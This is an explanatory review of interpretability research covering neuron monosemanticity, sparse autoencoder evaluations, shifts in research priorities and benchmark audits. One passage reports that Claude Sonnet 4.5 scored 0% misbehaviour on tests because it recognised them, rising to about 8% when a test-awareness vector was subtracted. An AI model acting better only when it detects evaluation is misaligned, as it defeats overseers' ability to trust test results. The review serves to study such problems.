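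Superposition offered an explanation. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained small networks to squeeze a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction assigned to one feature, b is a constant offset for each feature, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. With five features and two dimensions, the directions can be spaced 72° apart on a circle. If only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, then WᵀWx is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). With every entry of b set to −0.31, the output is (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0), so the network recovers the right feature at reduced strength. If features 1 and 3 are both on, the output is (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0), so the network wrongly activates feature 2.

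A network benefits from packing features together only when they rarely occur together. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an everyday example, in which a network given "dog" and "heart" at once might represent them as "apple". Each of the two hidden units in such a network helps represent several features, so each looks polysemantic.

Results on language models in 2023 seemed to confirm that individual neurons were poor units to interpret. Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0. At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues tried to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL automatically. They gave GPT-4 texts marked with a neuron's activations, and it wrote an explanation. A simulator then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other passages from the explanation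 alone, and they scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the actual activations. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons, or roughly 5,200, were interpretable.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues tested the neuron explanations that GPT-4 had rated most confidently. They checked whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fit its explanation and only on those, and whether intervening on the neuron changed how the model handled the concept. Even these explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the explanations implied. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became the main alternative to explaining individual neurons.

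### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that he and others had misread this evidence. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He says the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, which occur in a cat's face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while round shapes lower its activation. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that Cammarata revised the essay two weeks later to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

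He attributes most apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new meanings from its original one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

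For language models, the essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. They cover neuron poles, the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range, which Cammarata counts separately. Roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata also examined a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning.

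On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. The differences all matter:

- The 1.7% depended on the neuron, the explanation and the simulator together, so a readable neuron with a clumsy explanation failed. The new figures are judgements of whether a neuron has one main job.
- Splitting a neuron into poles makes a clean verdict easier, because a neuron with a different job at each end counts as two clean poles. If the two ends were independent, both would be clean in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons.
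- The result changes with how much weight the auditor gives to weak activations. Cammarata says this himself, and reports that the share of neurons without arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97% in small samples where he considered strong activations.
- Qwen3-32B is a different and much newer model than GPT-2 XL.

The 70% figure avoids the last of these problems. Sampling 500 neurons at random makes it uncertain by only about four percentage points either way, so the main doubt is about the standard for "one main meaning". The comparison shows that people and AI tools can now make sense of many neurons that the 2023 method couldn't explain, but not how much of the change comes from better tools rather than a more lenient standard.

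According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. He also thinks that several of the examples still look polysemantic and that the work doesn't significantly change the overall picture. Researchers will count one job for the "iy" neuron if they accept the history of its growth as a link between its meanings, but two if they look only at the texts.

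Nanda also told reporters that even if researchers can understand some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they have the complete picture, and that harmless-looking neurons could do something harmful in combination.

### The technical paper and the six checks

Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and replaced part of the argument about labels with tests of prediction. They report that a language model given only a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. AI agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

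The 95% is weaker evidence than it looks, because random text is an easy contrast. A description such as "sailing ships" would separate ship stories from random web pages even if the neuron responded only to the *Titanic*. Near misses, such as stories about other ships, would test the description better. The texts that activate a neuron most strongly have also been unreliable evidence, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found readable patterns for random directions in BERT about as often as for neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues include random directions as a baseline, and the gap between neurons and that baseline is more direct evidence than the 95% of whether neurons are special.

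Their interventions go further than most of the early work on neurons. The researchers ablated a neuron, then put back activations simulated from its description. When the neuron was strongly active, this reversed 73% of the damage that such a repair could have reversed. In that range, the descriptions capture much of what matters to the model's output, a better result than Huang and colleagues found for the 2023 explanations. This step matters because, as Hu and colleagues recall, how selectively a neuron responded in earlier image networks was a poor guide to its importance for the task.

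In another experiment, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2.0 per token (an invented figure), it would have risen by 0.058, and the model would have given the correct token about 6% less probability on average. The result suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on strong activations. But in almost any set of units, removing the smallest values should do less harm than removing others, so repeating the experiment on random directions would show how much of the result is specific to neurons.

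A neuron's effect may also be simpler than the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of its inputs doesn't mention "John". In the paper's sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

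That evidence, from researchers outside Goodfire, supports part of Cammarata's case, but it is separate from the question about polysemantic inputs. A neuron could promote "John" in one text and "Tuesday" in another without ever adding two concepts at once. Superposition predicts this kind of sharing, because it works best for features that rarely occur together.

A better test of the two theories is to change the size of the network. Superposition predicts that more unrelated concepts will share a neuron in a smaller network, whereas recursive generalisation predicts that neurons will cover coarser versions of the same concepts, such as one neuron for cars instead of several for different kinds of car. Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports finding the coarser concepts and no arbitrary mixing. This is good evidence for recursive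 generalisation in that family of image models if independent raters agree with his labels.

This may not carry over to language models. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which both theories can be right. If concepts are sparse and activations can't be negative, the statistically best code gives individual neurons individual concepts. If there are too few neurons for the concepts, the code becomes distributed. Language has many concepts, so which code a model uses may depend on its size and on which concepts a researcher cares about.

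Neurons do about as well against simpler alternatives as the SAE results might suggest. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons also need no training of their own, which is a practical advantage even where they perform worse.

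Completeness is the weakest point. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for small groups of neurons that are both necessary and sufficient for a prediction. In one case, six neurons and four "always on" neurons largely preserved the model's prediction when the researchers removed all other MLP computation in the same six layers. Many other prompts remained unexplained, possibly because the computation was spread over more neurons or the search missed the right ones. Nanda's worry about combinations applies to those prompts.

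The choice of texts matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's results are based on, and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself. Safety researchers most need an explanation to hold in these cases, but one fitted to ordinary text may fail there even if it remains accurate on a standard corpus.

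If the claim follows the pattern in the table, later work is most likely to uphold the finding that many neurons have readable roles and to weaken the claim that networks are clean more or less throughout, with no important role for superposition. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues already make the more modest claim, describing neurons as tractable units with a small number of roles and accepting that some are polysemantic.

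The audits' central judgement, that a neuron has one main job, still needs a check on whether the auditors could ever conclude otherwise. One of Cammarata's neurons seemed to respond to "pr", some encoded web addresses and Bengali text, until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali and found "pr" in both. However, a persistent enough search might find a link between almost any two sets of texts. Researchers could measure this by splicing together the activation records of two unrelated neurons, mixing these fakes with real neurons, and counting how often auditors report a single job for a fake without knowing which are which. A figure of 90% for real neurons would be much weaker evidence if auditors also reported a single job for half of the fakes than if they did so for one in a hundred.

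## How quickly researchers changed their minds

A published correction has little effect until other researchers read it and change what they do. This involves three delays:

- the time from a claim to the first published challenge;
- the time from that challenge to a response by the researchers who made the claim;
- the time from the challenge to a visible change in practice, such as a new routine check or a team moving to other work.

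The table dates each work by its first public version, because later versions can appear years afterward. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues released *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* in October 2018, but *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) attributes what seems to be the same finding to a 2020 paper. A dash marks a step that has no dated source but may still have happened.

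| Finding | Claim | First challenge | Response by the original authors | Visible change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | – | October 2018 | – | By April 2021 (at most 30 months) |
| Attention heatmaps | – | 2019 | – | – |
| Causal tracing | 2022 | 2023 | – | – |
| Contrast-consistent search | 2022 | 2023 | – | – |
| Subspace patching | – | 2023 | 2024 | – |
| SAEs | 2023 | January 2025 | – | March 2025 (about 2 months) |

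Publication years give only a rough measure of the time between a claim and a challenge, since a claim from 2022 and a challenge from 2023 may be a few weeks or nearly two years apart. The challenge to SAEs could be dated to January 2025, when the study of random transformers appeared, or earlier, because researchers had already described individual flaws such as feature absorption. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to the critique of attention heatmaps in the year it was published, but they were discussing a common practice rather than their own claim.

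The table has only six rows and many gaps, so it can't show a typical delay. Critiques are easy to date because they are papers, but a researcher who quietly stops using a method usually leaves no record.

The critique of saliency maps has the longest record of follow-up in later papers. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (April 2021) ran the randomisation test on every method it compared and gave the 2018 critique as the reason. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still used the test more than six years after the critique. Running the test had become a habit, but its limits were easier to forget. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* randomised layers of an image classifier and found that the saliency maps changed a lot. It took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, which is more than the test can show.

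### Citations, use, beliefs and money

The usual signs that researchers have changed their minds measure different things, and they can move in opposite directions.

| Sign | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | How much attention a work gets | Critics cite it too, and papers already under way keep appearing |
| Continued use | Whether a method is convenient and good enough for some purpose | People can use a method without believing the original claim about it |
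| Stated beliefs | What researchers are willing to say in public | People with strong views speak up more, and few give a number |
| Funding and staff time | What an organisation expects to pay off, compared with its other options | A better option elsewhere can draw money away even if nobody's belief has changed |

Citation counts are the easiest of these to collect but the hardest to interpret, because some papers cite a refuted finding as an example of a mistake. Suppose 100 papers a year cite a finding before its refutation and 150 do so afterwards, 80 of them as an example of a mistake. The citation count has risen by half, but the number of papers relying on the finding has fallen from 100 to 70.

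### SAEs from 2023 to early 2025

The SAE episode is the best documented because several people involved publicly explained their reasoning. In 2023, researchers found readable features in an artificially simple model with 512 neurons, including one that seemed to represent God. According to a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, optimism was high and tens of millions of dollars went into the field.

In an early progress update, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In July 2024, the company released the Gemma Scope collection. t3n's *So will Google Deepmind KI-Systemen in den „Kopf“ schauen*, the German version of an MIT Technology Review article, quotes the team's leader, Neel Nanda, who wanted to look inside a model and see whether it was being deceptive, and thought it should be possible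 to more or less read its thoughts.

The negative results on SAEs came close together in early 2025. The random-transformer study appeared in January, and AxBench found that SAEs steered worse than prompting. Kantamneni and colleagues released their 113-dataset comparison on 23 February. They remarked that there had been surprisingly few negative results on practical tasks until then. The positive results each came from a detailed study of a single example, with baselines of varying rigour. Kantamneni and colleagues' own preliminary write-up, a few months earlier, had been more favourable to SAEs than the paper.

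By then, according to Astral Codex Ten, researchers were confused and miserable. Techniques that had worked on simplified models failed on real ones, and different teams got different features from the same model. Features that had seemed specific turned out to be vague. The "God" feature, for example, might activate on any text that was loosely religious or awe-inspiring.

### DeepMind's decision

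In March 2025, after their SAE probes did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent, Smith and colleagues announced that they were giving fundamental SAE research lower priority for now. They found the probing result disheartening, but not enough of a reason to change course by itself. They also pointed to other groups' negative results on probing, steering and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model). Most successes with clear baselines came from niche or contrived settings.

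They still expected SAEs to help debug mysterious behaviour, and said they might return to SAE research if someone made progress on the core problems. Meanwhile, they planned to study how further training changes a model's internals, models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and models that reason at length before answering.

In an exchange with Marks, Nanda said that he had not made "such a drastic update" because of the probing experiment alone. His change of view was an aggregate of three things:

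- several attempts at practical tasks had failed, including probing under difficult conditions and unlearning;
- SAEs had shown many flaws, such as absorption, missing features and latents that often fail to activate when they should;
- the few successes seemed niche or contrived, or were limited to discovering things.

He admitted that the probing result had been more emotionally salient than the rest, and said his team disagreed about how much weight it deserved.

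The third item, the lack of a convincing use for SAEs, is a different kind of evidence than a failed experiment. Much of the field had been looking for good uses, so if SAEs were a large advance, somebody should have found one. How much this counts depends on how hard people had looked, and many had been working on the SAEs themselves rather than on uses for them.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (also presented in Nanda (2025), *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*) reports that the team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Lower error looked like progress, but nobody knew how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team felt that in the six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper it had learned little either way about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable. It learned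 far more from testing SAEs on practical tasks. On this account, much of the delay came from using a measure that could hardly show that SAEs were not useful, and less of it came from reluctance to accept bad news.

By then the team had changed its mind about more than SAEs. It had given up its earlier goal of almost completely reverse-engineering networks, and now started from problems that matter for safety and tried the simplest methods first. The introduction to Nanda's interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin describes his most ambitious vision for the field as "probably dead".

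### People who moved less, or in another direction

Marks had expected less of SAEs from the start. He thought many people saw them as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that needs an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes, and he agreed that these people needed to change their minds a lot. Marks had treated SAEs as a clustering method whose clusters are loosely connected to the model's mechanisms, and the evidence that SAEs are incomplete didn't count much against that. So he changed his view of SAEs less than Nanda did, but he thought more of the evidence should count against interpretability as a whole.

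Marks and the DeepMind researchers may also have differed about what interpretability is for. Marks estimated that about 35% of its expected value comes from discovering problems nobody anticipated, and suspected that the DeepMind researchers attributed nearly all of its value to such discoveries. He saw more value in cases where nobody has data that isolate an unwanted concept. One commenter replied that researchers could probably create such data with enough effort.

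Anthropic kept investing in interpretability research. In April 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more of this research and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, AI Frontiers reports. By then, the company's researchers had moved on to attribution graphs, which rely on tools closely related to sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

Anthropic's researchers also used simpler tools where those worked better. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found that the model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, because it had become better at recognising tests. When they subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind notes that SAEs did not beat this vector, which came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. So a company's continued investment in a method doesn't show that the method is the best one the company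 has.

DeepMind did not drop SAEs either. On 19 December 2025, it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025), the team repeats that fundamental SAE research is a low priority but hopes that the tools will be useful to others. The release covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. It also includes training changes aimed at two known flaws, absorption and latents that are active on too much text. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the release as a response to "a surge of recent work using SAEs". That surge suggests that confidence in SAEs had grown, while DeepMind's research priorities suggest the opposite. Both fit the view that SAEs are useful for exploring a model but no longer the best thing for that team to improve.

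Some researchers rejected the wider retreat from full reverse-engineering. Days after the DeepMind account, Leo Gao wrote in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that reports of its death were "greatly exaggerated", and pointed to progress on simpler and more faithful circuits. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each side is right about something important but misses something else.

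### How far three negative results should move someone

Part of the disagreement concerns how to combine several results. Bayes' rule gives the change in the odds that a hypothesis H is true:

new odds = old odds × P(results | H) / P(results | not H)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone is 75% confident that SAEs give a practical advantage on most tasks that matter for safety, which is odds of 3 to 1. Suppose also that a negative result has a probability of 30% if the claim is true and 90% if it is false. After one negative result, the odds are 3 × 0.3/0.9 = 1, so confidence falls to 50%.

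If three negative results are independent, each one divides the odds by 3:

3 × (0.3/0.9)³ = 1/9

That leaves 10% confidence in H.

But the results may share a cause. Kantamneni and colleagues, Smith and colleagues, and the AxBench team all worked mainly with Gemma 2 models and the SAEs from Gemma Scope. Suppose there is a 20% chance that these particular SAEs have a fault that makes every test come out negative, whatever better SAEs could do. To keep the probability of a single negative result at 30% and 90%, its probability without the fault has to be 12.5% if H is true and 87.5% if it is false. Then

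P(three negatives | H) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202

P(three negatives | not H) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875³ ≈ 0.736

The new odds are 3 × 0.202/0.736, or about 0.82, which is 45% confidence. Three results have lowered this person's confidence barely further than one did, because if H is true, three failures in a row almost certainly mean that the SAEs are faulty. A fourth negative result with the same SAEs would raise confidence slightly, to about 47%. If the fault were ruled out, the three results would multiply the original odds by (0.125/0.875)³, or 1/343, and leave less than 1% confidence in H.

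After a few similar failures, checking for a shared cause is more useful than repeating the test. Researchers did some of this. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results on a Llama model, and Smith and colleagues trained their SAEs further on chat data, which helped but did not close the gap. These checks make a fault in one set of SAEs a less likely explanation, so researchers should change their minds more than in the shared-cause example.

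The calculation also depends on what H is. In all three studies, the researchers knew in advance which concept they wanted to detect or steer. If H is "SAEs help people discover things they weren't looking for", these negative results are nearly as likely when H is true as when it is false, so confidence in H should hardly change. Nanda and Marks could therefore both reason correctly from the same data and still change their confidence by different amounts.

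### Two wider verdicts

Hendrycks and Hiscott drew a much broader conclusion in May 2025. They called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and recommended putting fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability. Their evidence includes saliency maps, BERT neurons, SAEs and a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In that study, researchers needed months to find a group of components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

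Hendrycks and Hiscott judge the record too harshly. They write that none of the findings "have stood the test of time", but later work upheld the claims that Othello-GPT uses an internal board and that backup heads compensate for missing name-mover heads. They say saliency maps barely change when a model's layers are randomized, but the maps from several methods did change. The failures also share causes, such as weak baselines and readable examples that nobody tested further, so they aren't independent evidence against the whole field. Hendrycks and Hiscott also have a stake in the approach they recommend, representation engineering, because their group has developed and used it. It finds patterns across many neurons and uses them to control a model. Closely related steering methods have also proved unreliable across prompts and models.

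The size of current models is a good reason, and a better one than the research record, to doubt that anyone will produce a complete explanation that people can understand. A model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out almost all of that detail, including the rare cases where risks often arise. This is a weaker objection to partial explanations of one behaviour, which may be enough for a particular job.

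In August 2025, ahead of a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic, Potts answered such doubts one at a time in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because people built them and can observe everything in them. He also lists cases where analysis led to better models, such as the discovery of induction heads, which helped researchers improve alternatives to the transformer.

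Potts concedes, however, that interpretability "has not really come close" to its goal on safety. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and its developers fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals contributed. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on behavioural testing in the near term, but he would also invest seriously in interpretability because he expects those tests to fail eventually.

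Potts and his opponents therefore agree on much of the evidence about safety but disagree about how long to wait. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came after both pieces, is close to the success story Potts was missing, because a behavioural test had failed and work on the model's internals partly repaired it. The audit only partly answers Hendrycks and Hiscott, because the researchers changed the model's behaviour with little understanding of how it worked. The DeepMind team also mentions that the vector might itself contain concepts related to misbehaviour, a possible confounder, though it doubts this happened.

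### Moving too far

Researchers can also overreact to both good and bad news. When Cammarata's essay on clean neurons appeared in October 2026, thezvi collected reactions from OpenAI employees who called it a possible turning point in scientific history. The collection also included a report that interpretability researchers thought the essay was merely fine.

The same caution applies to critiques. Someone who gave up on SAEs after reading the first version of the frozen-decoder study would have had to reconsider when a revision limited the study's worst result to three of four designs. SAE probes also do not always lose. The DeepMind team cites a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which they seemed better at detecting personal information, though they did worse on English-only data.

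*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) corrected the saliency test by showing that its outcome depends on the images and the task. In one experiment, each image contained a digit and a shape. One classifier learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. The saliency maps highlighted whichever object determined the answer and looked clearly different from the maps of a random network. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed this modified test, so the test gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

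This weakens the case for treating Guided Backpropagation as completely refuted, since its maps can reflect what a classifier has learned. But the maps still failed the test on the images used in 2018, so the original trust in them isn't restored. The qualification also seems to have spread more slowly than the critique. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review published more than two years after the qualification, still describes Guided Backpropagation in its section on randomisation tests as independent of the model's parameters.

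## What evidence the field now asks for, and whether papers supply it

Researchers largely agree on which checks a finding should pass. Lan and colleagues, in their guidelines for auditors, recommend running a method on null baselines, evaluating it on a random sample or the full dataset instead of hand-picked examples, following probes with interventions, and repeating patching experiments with several sets of prompts. They describe much of this advice as well known.

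It is hard to tell how many papers supply the evidence the field asks for. Surveys have mostly counted other things, such as the overstated wording that Joshi and colleagues measured, so what we know comes from individual papers and shared benchmarks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) for methods that find circuits or causal variables, and SAEBench scores sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

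| Recommended habit | Episode that prompted it | Signs of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Null baselines | Saliency maps that still outlined the object when a classifier's weights were random | Saliency papers ran the test in 2021 and 2025, and a 2026 study of neurons included random directions |
| Competing baselines on practical tasks | SAE probes that lost to logistic regression | SAEBench added a probing test based on that study's 113 datasets |
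| Causal tests after probing | Probes that found verb tense in networks with no use for it | Uneven: the Othello study intervened, but a 2025 study of deception probes did not |
| Reporting of ablation choices | An IOI circuit whose score changed with the ablation method | MIB fixes the replacement inputs, and one 2026 circuit study repeated its experiments with a second ablation |
| Held-out inputs | BERT neurons that seemed to mean something different in each dataset | MIB keeps a private test set |
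| Worst-case inputs | Circuits whose average error hid severe failures | The main scores in MIB and SAEBench do not single out the worst inputs |
| Several models and seeds | SAEs that learned different latents from the same data | MIB covers several models, and a 2026 study trained 96 SAEs |

Everyone who uses a benchmark runs the checks built into it. The other examples in the table may come from unusually careful papers.

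### How MIB scores circuits and causal variables

MIB compares methods on four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The main models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Not every pairing of model and task makes sense. GPT-2 small gets 92% of the IOI prompts right but only 6% of the colour questions, so a circuit for the colour questions would have little to explain.

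In the circuit track, a method picks out the connections that matter most for a task. The benchmark keeps the best 0.1% of them, then 0.2%, and so on through ten sizes up to 100%. Each time, it replaces all other activations with ones from a different input and calculates the faithfulness f, on the same scale that Hanna and Mueller used, where 1 matches the full model. With C_k as the circuit that contains a share k of the connections, the two scores are

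CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means the method finds components that help with the task. CMD (circuit-model distance) is best at 0 and gets worse when a circuit performs either below or above the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.4 over half the range of sizes and 1 over the rest, and a second method's have 0.8 and 1 over the same halves. The first method has the better CPR (1.2 against 0.9) but the worse CMD (0.2 against 0.1), probably because its circuits leave out heads that work against the right answer. Earlier papers used "faithfulness" both for finding helpful components and for matching the model, which made scores above 100% hard to interpret.

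As the formulas are written, circuits with 20% to 100% of the connections account for 80% of either score, so circuits small enough for a person to study contribute very little to it.

Mueller and colleagues accept Miller and colleagues' point that the replacement input partly defines the task, so they fix the replacements for each prompt. This makes methods comparable, but a different set of replacements could change the ranking. For IOI, the private test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data, so a method can't do well by memorising the public ones.

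The causal-variable track uses the test from causal abstraction. A method has to find features in the activations that match one step of an algorithm, such as "carry the 1" in 12 + 9.

DAS did best on this track, and SAE latents did no better than ordinary neurons. DAS has an advantage because it trains on much the same kind of intervention the track scores, whereas SAEs train without labels. Neurons have no such advantage, so the tie between SAEs and neurons is more informative. On the circuit track, the best methods estimate each component's effect or learn which components to keep. Mueller and colleagues take these clear differences between methods as a sign of real progress in the field.

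### Networks with a planted circuit

Nobody knows the right circuit for an ordinary model, so nobody knows the best CPR a method could reach. InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using networks built to contain a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues borrowed the idea and trained an extra model to perform IOI with a circuit they specified. They score each method on this model by its AUC for distinguishing the circuit's connections from all the others.

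The general objection is that planted circuits may not resemble learned ones. A designer may plant a clean algorithm with nothing like GPT-2 small's backup heads, so a method could recover every planted connection and still miss the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Which connections count as correct can also depend on the type of ablation, as Miller and colleagues found with compiled programs.

Planted circuits are better for identifying bad methods than for confirming good ones. If a method can't find a circuit that someone deliberately built into a model, its users need a good reason to trust it on a model where they can't check the answer.

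### Which SAE scores can be trusted

SAEBench is the standard test suite for SAEs. Most of its scores are indirect measures of whether an SAE has found the model's features. In May 2026, Chanin, who had helped to build SAEBench, published an audit of six of its scores:

- Sparse probing trains classifiers on a few latents. The original version uses 5 datasets.
- A later version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets and tunes each classifier by cross-validation.
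- Automated interpretability is a score based on written descriptions of latents, like the one Heap and colleagues used.
- RAVEL, originally a separate benchmark by Huang and colleagues (2024), tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact about an entity and leave the others alone.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all doctors are male. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher ablates the latents most associated with gender.
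- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the latents that matter most to a classifier for one profession, then compares the damage to that classifier with the damage to classifiers for other professions.

Chanin first scored the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about

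2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The factor 2.78 allows for having estimated s from only five runs.

He then followed SAEs through training. Four had very different designs, and four differed in only one setting. Each of the four similar SAEs had three training runs. A useful score should improve with training and should rank the similar SAEs consistently across runs.

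The third test used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Some features could be active only when a broader parent feature was active, to imitate how concepts nest. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, enough for about a quarter of the features. To measure an SAE's true quality, he paired its latents with the true features and averaged their cosine similarities.

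The controls included three damaged SAEs, with random weights or shuffled directions, and an "oracle" with exactly the true directions and activations. Other control tasks tested features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn. A good metric should give the oracle the highest score and give an SAE no credit for doing well on the rare features.

| Score | Smallest reliable difference | Separates similar SAEs | Correlation with true quality |
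|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.035 | No | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.004 | Yes | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | No | Not testable |
| RAVEL, disentangling score | 0.004 | Yes | Not testable |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.031 | No | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents ablated | 0.086 | No | −0.64 |
| TPP, 500 latents ablated | 0.039 | No | 0.60 |

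Both probing rows have the same correlations because one artificial version of the task stands in for both. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so artificial features can't test them.

Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP at all. With 500 latents ablated, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean untrained SAEs are better than trained ones. With the usual 10 latents, SCR ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even though SCR's correlation was 0.65. TPP's correlation of 0.60 is no more reassuring, because it was higher (0.71) on the control tasks with rare features. With 10 latents, TPP's correlation with true quality was −0.03.

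The 113-dataset version of probing was the most reliable score overall. It is based on a comparison from a study by Kantamneni and colleagues that criticised SAEs. In Korznikov and colleagues' study, fully trained SAEs beat those with a frozen decoder by only 0.03 on one-latent probing. A single comparison could reliably detect a gap of that size with the 113-dataset version, but not with the 5-dataset version.

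A reliable score may still fail to distinguish among the best SAEs. Probing with 16 latents couldn't be used to identify the best one, because accuracy on single features that the SAEs could learn was above 99% for almost every trained SAE, while their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Most scores also ranked the four similar SAEs almost independently of one another (the average rank correlation was 0.08), so a researcher could get a different winner by choosing a different score.

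The audit's training test used only one model, Gemma-2-2B. When Chanin varied how he built the artificial data, SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though some of that spread is due to chance. The result from any one artificial dataset is therefore a weak guide to real models, and Chanin accepts that even the scores that passed may be wrong for language models.

### Do papers state their assumptions?

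In May 2026, Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing to see whether each stated the assumptions that connect its experiments to its causal claims.

| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly, 8 implicitly |
| Does the paper state the assumptions behind the claim? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all |
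| Does it test whether the assumptions could be false? | 0 fully, 3 partly, 7 not at all |
| Does it treat a good score as if it justified the causal claim? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

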